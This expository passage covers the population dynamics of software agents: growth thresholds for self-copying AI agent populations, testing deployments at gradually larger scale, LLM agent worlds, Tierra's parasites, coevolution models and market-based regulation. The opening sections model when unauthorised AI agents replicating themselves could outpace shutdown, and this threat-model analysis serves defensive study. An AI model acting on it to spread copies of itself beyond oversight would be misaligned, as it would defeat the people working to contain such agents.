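As an invented example, suppose κ is 0.5, μ is 0.1 and p is N/(N + 40). Growth requires a success probability above 0.1/0.5, or 20%, so the population must have more than ten agents to grow. The table shows what happens on average during one attempt.

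| Agents | Chance of success | Agents added | Agents lost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 33% | 3.3 | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| 40 | 50% | 10.0 | 4.0 | +6.0 |
| 100 | 71% | 35.7 | 10.0 | +25.7 |

Ten agents is an unstable equilibrium, like the tipping point between the two databases that improve with use. If each agent worked alone, with the formula's success rate for a single agent (one in 41), the population would gain about 1.2% and lose 10% during each attempt, so it would shrink at the same rate whether it had ten agents or a thousand.

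The equation describes averages, but luck matters near the threshold because a single success increases the population by half. Starting from ten agents, the first five attempts all fail about 39% of the time, leaving about six agents. A population slightly above the threshold can therefore still die out, and one slightly below it can escape extinction.

### Testing the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the fraction of agents lost is the same at every population size, but a large population may be easier to notice. Suppose this fraction in the illustration is 0.1 plus 0.002 for each agent. The critical size then rises from 10 to about 14, and growth stops at about 146 agents. If each agent added 0.005 instead, no population could grow.

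They also assume that resources don't run out. If κ fell in a straight line from 0.5 to zero as the population approached 200, the critical size would be about 11, almost the same as before, and the population would level off at about 149. Scarcity limits how large such a population becomes, but in this example it does little to stop growth from starting.

A third assumption, that each success adds agents in proportion to the group's size, matters more for whether there is a threshold. Crawley and Tanaka justify it by supposing that a success opens up something every member can use at the same time. If each success in the illustration instead added ten agents whatever the group's size, the threshold would disappear. Any population below 60 would grow on average, because a small group that succeeded would gain far more per member. The gain from each success therefore has to keep pace with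 the group's size for there to be a threshold, even if larger groups succeed more often.

Crawley and Tanaka derive their own curve for p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work by a constant factor. They assume that a small increase in depth always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing, and that the useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents. This gives:

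1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success probability at a size that someone has tested, N_ref. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, which measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, but growth requires 20%. They set β at 0.035, so doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. The critical size is then about 463 agents. The laboratory would correctly conclude that 16 agents can't sustain themselves, even though 500 copies of the same model could.

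Larger groups may also waste effort on coordination. In one variation, useful work levels off as the group grows, for instance because every result must pass through one evaluator. With a levelling-off scale of 1,500 agents, the critical size rises to about 550, and no population can grow if β is below about 0.026. In another variation, extra agents eventually get in each other's way, and only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Crawley and Tanaka note that this upper limit applies only if the congestion is unavoidable. If surplus agents can sit idle or form separate groups, the work levels off instead of falling.

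### The case for testing larger populations in steps

Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing". A laboratory would gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment and measure how the success rate changes. It would then estimate the critical size and keep its deployments smaller than that. It would have to repeat this process for every new generation of models. In their example, raising the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% would lower the critical size from about 463 to about 90.

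The gap between use and testing supports their case. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

Those results also show how hard it is to estimate a threshold from small groups. OpenAI reported success rates for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of computer-security skills, at five levels of reasoning effort. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to each level and got β values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example above, these values would put the critical size from about 1,780 agents down to about 88. This range is calculated here and is not a published result. The test didn't involve adding agents to a population, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from three points.

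They also say that their model doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold. The recommendation doesn't depend on the exact curve, though. If success might rise with the number of agents, a test of 16 agents is weak evidence about 10,000. A harder problem is that a laboratory can measure p(N) but has much less control over κ and μ, which depend on resources and defences outside the laboratory.

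Shutting down unauthorised agents faster would help defenders whatever the exact shape of p(N), so they could make progress without knowing how capable a large group would be. In the invented illustration, increasing the fraction lost from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the critical size from 10 to about 27. At 0.3 the critical size is 60, and at 0.5 no population can grow, even if every attempt succeeds.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems.

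### Why populations of language-model agents died out

A population that people want to keep can die out because its members don't replace themselves. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin placed 20 language-model agents on a 50-by-50 grid with opposite edges joined. Each agent started with 50 units of energy and lost one at every step. It gained energy by moving onto food, and could give energy to its neighbours or take energy from them. It died when its energy ran out or after 100 steps. An agent without food would starve at step 50, and even a well-fed one had to reproduce within 100 steps to leave descendants.

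Agents used energy to reproduce, and each offspring inherited its parent's personality settings with small changes. Agents could send messages to others nearby and leave written notes, which the paper calls artifacts, on the grid. Notes could outlast the agents that wrote them, so later generations could read and edit them. All the agents ran on the same 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

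The researchers compared eight conditions, running each one five times. A run ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps. In the standard condition, food was scarce and concentrated in one part of the grid, agents saw only one step of their history, and a short prompt told them to choose their own goals. The table gives average lifetimes for this condition and five others.

| Condition | Difference from the standard condition | Average lifetime of the population (steps) |
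|---|---|---|
| Inert | Agents could write notes but not read or use them | 2,251 |
| Core | None (the standard condition) | 1,671 |
| No motivation | The prompt gave only the rules of the world | 1,590 |
| Long memory | Agents saw 20 steps of their history | 755 |
| Abundance | Food was plentiful, and agents saw 20 steps of their history | 419 |
| Creative | The prompt urged agents to create and innovate | 108 |

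One of the two remaining conditions removed the personality settings, and the other deducted 10 units of energy for each note. *TerraLingua* lists the deduction among the conditions that led to rapid extinction.

The creative populations lasted barely longer than one agent's maximum lifespan. Their agents wrote notes and neglected food and reproduction. Another language model, which labelled each agent's actions from the logs, recorded only 0.018 births per agent, or fewer than one birth per run with 20 founders. A population needs about one birth for every death to sustain itself, so these populations were failing from the start, whatever the grid's carrying capacity.

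Agents also had shorter lives when they were shown more history. The long-memory condition differed from the standard one only in showing agents the last 20 steps instead of one, and their average lifetime fell by more than half. The researchers suggest that the longer prompts overloaded the agents and made their decisions less stable. The inert populations fit this explanation, because their agents had less to read and lasted longest.

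Populations with plentiful food (the abundance condition) died out sooner than those in the long-memory condition, which differed only in its food supply. Groups in the abundance condition fought more, claimed territory and took energy from intruders. But fighting can't be the whole explanation, because individual agents were most aggressive in the inert condition. With only five runs per condition, some of the differences may be due to chance.

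The labels also give little information about the order of events, because the researchers averaged them over whole runs. Conflict could have caused the decline in the abundance condition or grown worse as the population failed. Every run started with 20 agents, so the runs also don't show whether there was a critical population size.

Differences in how long agents lived may explain why *TerraLingua*'s result for abundant food differs from the exponential growth that Masumori and Ikegami observed. Masumori and Ikegami had switched off attacks in that experiment, and their agents died only if they ran out of energy. A well-fed agent could live through the whole run and reproduce whenever it had enough energy, so even occasional births made the population grow. In *TerraLingua*, every agent died within 100 steps, and a population that stopped reproducing soon disappeared, however much food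 was left on the grid.

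## When the agents themselves evolve

A population can stay the same size while the programs in it change completely. Suppose the office jobs have settled at their 60–40 split between servers A and B, each job gets one unit of work done a minute, and owners copy the jobs that run fastest. One copy on A contains an error that makes it claim two shares of the server's time. It gets about 1.97 units a minute, while the other 59 jobs on A get 0.98. Owners copy the faster version until every job claims two shares, and then each job gets one unit a minute again. The split and the speeds are the same as before, but an original job would now run at about half speed.

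Even when the numbers of each existing kind of program are in equilibrium, the set of kinds may therefore still change. Unlike switching among fixed strategies, copying with errors keeps adding new kinds, and each can change what the other programs earn. In the office, a version that claimed three shares would spread next. In biology, a species may have to keep evolving just to do as well as before, because its rivals are evolving too. Biologists call this pressure the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

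### Programs that copy themselves

In most evolutionary software, the simulator scores each candidate and copies the best ones. The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted a system without a scoring rule, so in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) he introduced Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs copy themselves. A trait spreads if it leads to more copies, even if it does so by exploiting other programs.

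Tierra's memory usually held about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which did nothing except reproduce. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its size, and reserved a free block of memory that large. Then it copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and the copy started running as a separate program.

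Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns. Once memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that make errors are deleted sooner.

The simulator also flips bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains a copying error. In an ordinary machine language, almost any such change would break the program. Ray made the programs less fragile by using only 32 instructions and by replacing numerical addresses with short patterns. To jump to another piece of code, a processor searches nearby memory for the matching pattern, and the nearest match may lie inside a different program. Programs can read and run each other's code but can't overwrite it.

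### Parasites and the defences against them

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* shows how a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. In the ancestor program, the pattern 1100 marks the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If an error turns the first pattern into the second, the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. Its offspring has no copying routine, but when the offspring's processor searches for one, it may find a neighbour's and run that. The offspring can therefore reproduce only beside a complete program, but it has 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

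Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They were the first of several new kinds.

| Kind of program | Example's size (instructions) | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Immune host | 79 | Prevents the original parasite from persisting |
| Resistant parasite | 51 | Persists alongside an immune host |
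| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Reproduces only beside similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Captures processors that pass between social programs |

With mutation off, the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite coexist indefinitely. Their numbers rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey in the Lotka–Volterra equations. When hosts are scarce, most parasites have none within range. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper deletes the parasites sooner and the hosts recover. With mutation on, new kinds of program can disrupt this cycle.

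Immunity was the hosts' first defence against parasites. An account of Tierra from Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, describes one form. A parasite's processor loses its record of the parasite's size and location while it is running the host's code. The host loses its own record too, so it has to measure itself again before every copy, which uses processor time. Parasites can get round the defence by also remeasuring themselves. In Ray's tests, one immune host eliminated the original parasite, and only one of 15 parasites with 51 instructions each could persist alongside it.

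Hyper-parasites let a parasite's processor run their copying routine but never send it back. They load it with their own size and location, so it makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Social programs evolved in that population and soon dominated it. They were 24% smaller than the ancestor, partly because they relied on neighbours to catch their jumps and pass them on. Cheaters then invaded by placing themselves between these neighbours. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions.

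Each of these arrangements could last only until a suitable mutation appeared, so testing against the existing kinds would have revealed little about the next one. The sequence also depended on Ray's choice to let programs run each other's code. If Tierra had prevented this, as the encapsulation that Miller and Drexler recommended would do, the 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced.

### How much Tierra's population changed

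Ray also found that parasites can preserve diversity. He started a community with hosts of 20 different sizes and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting community, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Ray compares the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence keeps others from disappearing. He reports only this one comparison, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

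With mutation on, turnover was high. One run of 526 million instructions produced programs of 366 sizes, of which only 93 ever reached a population of five. About a dozen fairly persistent sizes typically coexisted.

But the population could change suddenly after a long period of calm. In Ray's longest runs, the rules for sharing processor time favoured neither large nor small programs. Programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, so the population would have seemed settled to anyone who stopped watching after 150 million. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions.

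The population often died out when mutations hit every program or every second program in each generation. A mutation rate of one in four produced efficient programs fastest, and the best of these needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, compared with the ancestor's 839. Diversity was greatest and lasted longest at one in eight or one in 16. In a run of 15 billion instructions, one program evolved a way to double its share of processor time, the same trick as in the office example.

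### Echo and a version with random encounters

Tierra's diversity could come from the ways programs exploit each other or from a steady supply of copying errors. In *The Ecology of Echo* (1997), Hraber, Jones and Forrest tried to separate these causes by comparing Echo, a simulated ecosystem, with a version in which the way agents treated each other was random.

An Echo agent's genome is made of letters, and each letter is also a resource. Agents gather letters from their site, and in these experiments they reproduced once they had stored twice the letters needed to copy their genome. Sites also removed letters from agents as a tax, and agents without enough letters to cover it died.

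Part of the genome forms tags that other agents can see, and part forms hidden conditions. One agent attacks another if its combat condition matches the start of the other's offence tag, and the winner takes all of the loser's letters. Similar matching determines who trades and who mates. Mutation changes both tags and conditions, so who attacks whom can evolve.

In the random version, agents chose to fight, trade or mate by tossing weighted coins, so their tags no longer mattered. Some selection remained, because a short genome still took fewer resources to copy than a long one.

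Hraber and colleagues ran both versions on worlds of 1, 4, 16 and 64 sites, with 20 runs for each combination of world size and length of run. They counted every distinct genome as a species and fitted the results to the standard equation for how the number of species, S, grows with area, A:

S = cAᶻ

The exponent z measures how fast diversity grows with area. The last two rows of the table come from the fitted lines and are approximate.

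| Measure | Original Echo | Random encounters |
|---|---|---|
| z after 1,000 cycles | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| z after 10,000 cycles | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Species on one site after 10,000 cycles | 36 | 55 |
| Species on 64 sites after 10,000 cycles | 1,700 | 1,000 |

Evolved interactions were associated with fewer species in a small world and more in a large one, possibly because successful genomes can take over a single site, while different genomes succeed on sites that are far apart.

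The number of species rose faster with area in Echo than on natural islands, where z is typically about 0.25. Quadrupling the area multiplies the number of species by about 1.4 on such islands but by about 3.6 in the original Echo. Hraber and colleagues suggest that too few species went extinct in Echo, and that counting every genome as a species may have inflated the total. They took a census at the end of each run and didn't measure how often one species replaced another, so their results are much better evidence about diversity than about turnover.

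### When coevolution freezes

Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, asked when a set of coevolving species would stop changing. In their model, each species has N traits, each either present (1) or absent (0). A species' fitness is the average of its traits' contributions, which are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each trait's contribution depends on whether the trait is present, on K other traits of the same species, and on C traits in each species linked to that species.

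In one example, a species has three traits and no links. Its fitness is 0.83 with only the first trait and 0.70 with all three. A species with all three can't improve by changing one trait, because any such change lowers its fitness to 0.63, 0.53 or 0.40. It is stuck on a local peak, even though a better combination exists. Raising K creates more peaks, so a species gets stuck sooner and usually at a lower fitness.

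Links between species can remove these peaks. When a linked species changes one of its traits, new random contributions replace the old ones, and a combination that was a peak may no longer be one. In the basic simulations, each species in turn tried a random change to one trait and kept the change if it raised its own fitness. The system froze once every species was on a peak. This is a kind of Nash equilibrium in which no species can gain by changing a single trait, though it might gain by changing several at once.

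Roughly, the system freezes quickly if K is greater than C times the number of species linked to each one, and keeps changing for a very long time if K is smaller. Kauffman and Johnsen tested this with K at 10, C at 2 and every species linked to all the others. With four species, C times the number of links is 6, and the system froze within 2,000 generations. With eight species the product is 14 and with 16 it is 30, and neither system had frozen after 8,000 generations. The 16 species had an average fitness only slightly above 0.5, which is what random traits would give. As in May's criterion, more and stronger links make the system less stable, but here they destabilise the species' traits rather than their population sizes.

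In systems between the frozen and the constantly changing ones, some species can stay fixed while others evolve. Kauffman and Johnsen linked 25 species to their immediate neighbours on a square grid, with C = 1. Average fitness was highest when K was about 8 to 10. No grid with K at 8 or below froze within 200 generations, while grids with K = 10 froze gradually and those with K = 14 froze quickly. The rough rule would put the boundary at a K of about 4 for a species with four neighbours, so it is a poor guide to the exact value.

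To study avalanches, they let a grid freeze, then changed the outside conditions of one species. If that species adapted, its neighbours might have to adapt too, and so on across the grid. Disturbances of the same size caused many small avalanches and a few large ones. With K at 10, the distribution of sizes seemed to approach a power law, which has no typical size. With higher K, large avalanches were rarer. The K = 10 result came from 228 avalanches on a 25-species grid. That is enough to show that small causes can have effects of very different sizes, but not to establish a power law.

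In another version, each species' population changed as well as its traits. When species had up to eight neighbours, the average population was largest at K = 4, where it was 2,264, compared with 1,593 at K = 0 and 1,276 at K = 16. Even at K = 4, each species changed its traits 14 times on average, so populations could be large without traits staying fixed.

In software, K could represent how much the parts of one program depend on each other, and C how much they depend on the details of another program. Developers can reduce C by having programs communicate through a fixed interface, so that a change inside one program doesn't force changes in the others.

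### Stability as settled probabilities

A multi-agent system can be defined as stable if the probabilities of its possible states converge to an equilibrium distribution, even if the population never stops changing. Maria Chli, Philippe De Wilde and colleagues proposed this definition, and *Stability of Evolving Multi-Agent Systems* (De Wilde and Briscoe, 2011) extended it to populations that evolve.

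They treat the population as a Markov chain, a random process in which the odds of the next state depend only on the current one. A state describes all the agents at one moment, including which are dead. Convergence then means that the probability of each state j settles to a fixed value:

Pr(Xₜ = j) → pⱼ

For an evolving population, De Wilde and Briscoe also require that some states end up more likely than others. They measure the degree of instability by the entropy of the final probabilities, which is a measure of how spread out they are:

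δ = −Σ pⱼ log_N(pⱼ)

N is the number of possible states. δ is 0 if the system always ends up in the same state and approaches 1 as all states become equally likely.

For example, suppose a population either contains the best possible agent or doesn't. In each generation, it has a 2% chance of losing that agent if it has it, and an 18% chance of gaining it if it doesn't. The probability of having the agent settles at 0.18/(0.02 + 0.18), or 90%, whatever the starting point. With two states, δ is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47. The population keeps moving between the states, but it is stable under this definition because the probability of each state settles to a fixed value.

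De Wilde and Briscoe developed the definition for Digital Ecosystems, networks meant to help small companies find and combine software services. Their related paper, *Digital Ecosystems*, describes a design in which a user requests an application and the user's computer evolves combinations of available services until one fits. Successful combinations then spread to other computers, and the connections they travel along grow stronger.

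The 2011 simulation started with 300 agents, each with three to six numerical attributes. An agent's fitness depended on how closely its attributes matched those in a user's request:

fitness = 1 / (1 + total difference from the requested attributes)

A perfect match scores 1, and a total difference of 1 halves the score. In each generation, fitter agents were more likely to survive, 10% of the survivors mutated, and 10% exchanged attributes with others. De Wilde and Briscoe grouped the population's states by the fitness of its best agent and averaged the results of 10,000 runs.

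No run had a perfect agent before generation 178, and every run had one after generation 482. The probability that the best agent had half the maximum fitness peaked at 5.3% in generation 61 and was zero after generation 113. By generation 1,000, which stood in for infinite time, δ was 0. The agents still weren't all identical, because mutation continued.

Further runs varied the mutation rate. δ stayed at 0 for rates up to 60%, rose to between 0.08 and 0.16 at 70%, and came close to 0.5 at 80% and above. It was also 0 with no mutation, but those populations stayed at 5% to 10% of the maximum fitness, so a low δ doesn't mean that the agents perform well.

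### What settled probabilities can miss

Local stability describes how a system responds to a small push away from equilibrium, whereas De Wilde and Briscoe's definition is about the long-run probabilities of the system's states. A system can be stable in one sense but not the other. For example, when the office jobs use old figures, the balanced split can be locally unstable, so the load on server A keeps swinging. But because the jobs decide at random moments, the timing of the swings becomes unpredictable, and the probability of each load settles to a fixed value.

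The definition also does not account for how long a bad state lasts. If both chances in the two-state example were 100 times smaller, the final probabilities and δ would be the same, but a population that lost its best agent would take about 556 generations on average to regain it, instead of about six. In an extreme case, a population that is certain to die out has a δ of 0, because it always ends in the same state.

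δ also depends on how many states the researcher counts. With the same 90% and 10% probabilities but 98 additional states that never occur, it would fall from 0.47 to 0.07.

A more basic problem, which De Wilde and Briscoe acknowledge, is that most Markov chains with a finite number of states and fixed, positive transition probabilities pass the test. They see the definition as a first step towards control, because an operator can use settled probabilities to calculate the expected damage from bad states. But in their simulation, a fixed request determined each agent's fitness, so no agent's evolution changed what counted as success for the others. In Tierra, new kinds of program did change which programs could reproduce, and the population could shift abruptly after a billion instructions with little change. Probabilities estimated before such a shift would have been of little use after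 it.

### Programs evolved by language models

Random changes rarely improve a program, but a language model can suggest changes that are more likely to work. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve warriors, the programs that compete in the 1984 game Core War. Warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code, and the last one running wins.

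The researchers began with a single warrior. In each round, the language model wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and simulated battles determined which were best. To preserve variety, the method kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many processes a warrior started and how much memory it covered. The winner of each round had to do well against all previous winners, which stayed in the game unchanged.

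For comparison, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors for only one round against a single opponent. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28%. With more rounds, the winners did better against human-written warriors they had not trained against. Winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar solutions, such as the eyes of insects and mammals.

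The design probably helped the warriors settle on a general strategy. Old winners never evolved in response to new ones, and each new winner made up a smaller share of the opposition, from one of two opponents in the second round to one of 20 in the 20th. Kumar and colleagues point out that the opposition therefore changes less and less, and they kept the old winners partly to prevent endless cycles. In Tierra, every program still running could keep evolving, so hosts and parasites had no such fixed opposition.

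Suzuki and Arita (2025), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Words*, let all the competitors change, but the competitors were animal names instead of programs. When two names met on a grid, a language model decided which animal was stronger, and the winner's name replaced the loser's. The model also supplied the mutations by suggesting similar animals. In a run of 2,000 steps with 200 competitors, 3,704 names appeared. Blue whales were the most common at first, then venomous and poisonous species such as the golden poison frog, and finally a malaria parasite, which reached 60% of the population. Some of this turnover may come from how the model judged strength. If its judgements ran in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, every name could lose to another.

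## Markets and prices as a way to regulate software agents

To keep out parasites like Tierra's, Miller and Drexler wanted to combine encapsulation with charges for the resources programs use. A program could then get what it needed only by offering something in exchange, so they expected cooperation to spread.

### Trade and predation

Miller and Drexler treat a market as one kind of ecosystem and ask which strategies survive in it. In a biological ecosystem, animals have to eat other organisms, and the prey gets nothing in return. Predators evolve better teeth and prey better armour, and both sides spend resources on the contest. Competition between plants can also be wasteful. Trees spend energy growing tall trunks to intercept each other's light, whereas cooperating plants could cover the ground like grass and store that energy as sugar or starch.

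Their idealised market has three basic rules. Encapsulation prevents theft, only a currency's own mint can issue it, and no program can use another's trademark. Under these rules, a program that gave everything away would run out of resources, and one that relied on gifts would receive none. That leaves trade, from which both sides expect to gain. Producers in the same industry still compete, as species in the same niche do, but for customers.

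The rules don't prevent fraud, because a seller can take the money and deliver something useless. But repeated trade resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since a cheated buyer can go elsewhere and warn others. Fraudulent sellers may do well at first, but careful buyers then outcompete careless ones, and the frauds lose their customers. Miller and Drexler therefore expect the surviving strategy to be "productive and wary". A buyer who deals with each seller only once would need a reputation service to get the same protection.

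The ecological analogy holds best for competition and selection. It holds less well for the links between niches, because species in a food web eat one another, while participants in a market trade. In one respect, a software market is closer to biology than a human market is, because a successful program could hold its own money, buy processor time and copy itself. When a business idea succeeds, the money goes to the people who use it, not to the idea itself.

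Miller and Drexler's comparison favours markets partly because their animals can use force and their market programs can't, so much of the cooperation follows from the rules. An open system would have to enforce those rules on machines with many owners. They also list monopolies, public goods and economy-wide slumps among the problems that their rules leave unsolved. A computer can block a theft without information about the rest of the system, but it needs information from the whole system to recognise a slump. Miller and Drexler suggest building markets without safeguards against slumps and observing what happens.

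### Why programs should pay

The parasite in EURISKO prospered because rules could award each other "interestingness" without giving anything up. Banning self-reward would not have solved this, since two rules could still reward each other, or one could pass resources back to the rule that had judged it favourably. Miller and Drexler's remedy was a currency that programs can transfer but not create. Suppose two useless programs have 100 units between them and together pay 2 units a round for processor time. However much they pay each other, they run out of money after 50 rounds unless someone outside the pair gives them more.

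Prices also carry information. A program that occupies a processor keeps others from using it, and *Markets and Computation* argues that in a working market the price reflects the value of those other uses. A program then needs only the simple local rule of making something if it will sell for more than its inputs cost. In the office, a job due in five minutes could outbid an overnight backup even if no scheduler had access to either deadline.

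Bidding and accounting take processor time, so charging for very small tasks would use more resources than it saved. *Markets and Computation* predicts that small programs will therefore group together, as workers do in firms, and share resources within the group without charging for each use.

*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) works out how to apply markets to a single machine. Programs would bid for processor time in repeated auctions, and their bids would rise steadily while they waited. Programs would also negotiate over storage, which would let the system recover memory from groups of abandoned objects that refer only to one another, even if the objects belonged to owners who didn't trust each other.

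### Spawn, a working market in computer time

In *Spawn* (1992), Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues describe a market they built at Xerox PARC and ran on a network of workstations. The market sold slices of time on machines that their owners were not using. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice, which usually lasted 60 seconds in the experiments on real machines, and the winning task had the machine to itself for that time.

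Bidders could not see each other's bids. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. For example, if three tasks bid 5, 3 and 2 cents, the first would win and pay 3 cents. Under this rule a task has no reason to bid less than a slice is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. A slice with only one bidder was free. A running task could keep its machine by paying the current price for another slice. If it couldn't pay, the system terminated it, and it could not restart or move.

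Each user's application received a steady income. Administrators set this income, or the user earned it by selling time on their own workstation. The application was a tree of tasks, with a manager at the top that divided the income among the tasks below it. Any managers among those tasks divided their shares in the same way, and no manager could create money. The tree grew when prices were low, because the same income paid for more machines, and shrank when prices rose.

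The main experiments used Monte Carlo simulations, which average the results of many random trials and so divide easily into separate tasks. Spawn ran these on one to nine machines at about 90% of the speed the machines could have reached without it.

In the long run, a fair market would give each application a share of machine time equal to its share of the income. Two simulated runs came fairly close to this.

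| Simulated machines | Shares of income | Shares of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 62%, 31%, 6% | 68%, 26%, 6% |
| 64 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 52%, 31%, 17% |

Prices also settled near the expected level, which is the total income per second divided by the number of machines.

| Machines | Expected price per second | Average price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (real) | $0.0100 | $0.0098 | 13% |
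| 12 (real) | $0.0050 | $0.0049 | 14% |
| 64 (simulated) | $0.1875 | $0.1879 | 14% |

The market adapted when demand changed. Two applications with equal incomes were sharing six machines at $0.0033 a second when Waldspurger and colleagues added a third with twice the income of either. The price rose to $0.0067 within a few auctions, in line with the doubling of total income. In another run, a new application with 70% of the income waited 155 seconds for its first machine, but then obtained about 60% of the machine time.

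Prices were harder to equalise across a network in which each machine communicated with only four neighbours, because well-funded tasks tended to cluster together and push up local prices. Waldspurger and colleagues fixed this by having managers fund only the tasks on the cheapest machines. Larger networks still took longer to equalise. With 16 simulated machines, the variation in total earnings between machines fell to 13% of the average within 25 time slices. With 64 machines, it was still 25% after 50 slices.

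Spawn's average price was stable partly because its buyers had fixed incomes and bid all the money they had, so total spending could not exceed total income for long. No task tried to forecast prices, resell its time or wait for a better deal. The results are good evidence that a market can divide machines among a few well-behaved applications, but much weaker evidence about markets where agents react strategically to prices.

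Even these simple buyers could make the price of a single machine swing widely. Waldspurger and colleagues studied one repeated auction with three bidders that received $1, $2 and $3 a round and saved whatever they didn't spend. The average price was $6, equal to their total income, but individual prices ranged from $3 to $8.

The price swings because winning uses up a bidder's savings. Suppose the three bidders have $2, $8 and $7. The second wins, pays $7 and has $1 left. After they next receive income, they have $3, $3 and $10, so the third wins and pays only $3. The price has fallen by more than half, although neither demand nor supply has changed. Waldspurger and colleagues suggested skipping the auction and giving each task machine time in direct proportion to its income. This would be fair from the start and keep the price steady.

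### When prices make agents overreact

Prices can also make a system less able to tolerate old information. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed reducing overuse by charging each user for the loss it causes others. In the two-resource example from earlier sections, suppose 80% of agents use resource 1. Without charges, the payoff from resource 2 is 0.21 higher. Pigou's charges would be 1.23 on resource 1 and 0.60 on resource 2, widening the gap to 0.84 and giving agents a much stronger reason to leave the crowded resource.

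With σ at 0.25, these charges move the equilibrium share on resource 1 from 70% to 74%, close to the best share, 75%. The average payoff before charges rises slightly, from 6.23 to 6.25. But the critical delay falls from 0.57 to 0.11 of the mean time between decisions, because agents now react about four times as sharply to the same imbalance. These figures are calculated directly from Huberman and Hogg's payoffs and are not published results.

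In this example, a designer would accept a large loss of stability for a gain of about 0.3%. Limiting how fast prices can change, as engineers did with the ARPANET's link costs, could reduce the swings.

### Price wars between automated sellers

Prices can cycle even when every agent has current information. In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) simulated five programs that sold the same product at no cost to themselves. A quarter of buyers checked one seller's price, a quarter compared two prices, and half compared all five. Each buyer had a maximum price between 0 and 1. If the sellers had acted as a cartel, each would have charged 0.5 and earned an average profit of 0.05.

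The most aggressive programs repeatedly switched to the price that would earn them the most as long as rivals' prices stayed the same. This was usually slightly below the cheapest rival's price. The cheapest seller gets all the buyers who compare every price, two fifths of those who compare two and a fifth of those who check one, which adds up to 65% of all buyers. (Kephart and colleagues put this share at 80%, but the threshold price they calculated corresponds to 65%.) The most expensive seller gets 5%.

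Prices fell in small steps to about 0.02, where a seller could earn more by charging 0.5 to the 5% of buyers who would still come to it. Once one seller raised its price, the others began undercutting the new price, and the cycle repeated. The sellers changed prices at random moments, so the cycle didn't depend on simultaneous decisions. It arose because, at any fixed set of prices, at least one seller could earn more by changing its own.

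Kephart and colleagues compared this strategy with two others. "Derivative followers" kept moving their price in the same direction until their profit fell, then reversed. "Game-theoretic" sellers chose prices at random from a calculated equilibrium distribution.

| Strategy | Average profit if all five sellers use it | Profit of one user among four derivative followers |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.0129 | 0.0536 |
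| Undercutting | 0.0337 | 0.0690 |
| Derivative following | 0.0387 | 0.0387 |

Derivative followers earned the most as a group, but any one of them could nearly double its profit by switching to undercutting. If all five switched, each would earn less than before, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Sellers also had an incentive to change their prices more often, because the fastest undercutter earned the most. Kephart and colleagues noted that if several online booksellers checked rivals' prices on a million titles every few minutes, a price-comparison site could receive over a billion requests a day. The site would earn nothing from these requests because the booksellers would not be buying. The proposed solution was a small charge for each comparison.

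Price wars were shorter when sellers took later profits into account. In a market with two sellers, undercutters earned 0.0892 each. Kephart and colleagues then replaced them with programs that learned from experience to consider later profits. One learner cut its price sharply early in a price war, which led the other to return to the high price sooner. Prices never fell below 0.44, and the two learners earned 0.1254 and 0.1171. Their prices were steadier than the undercutters', but buyers paid more.

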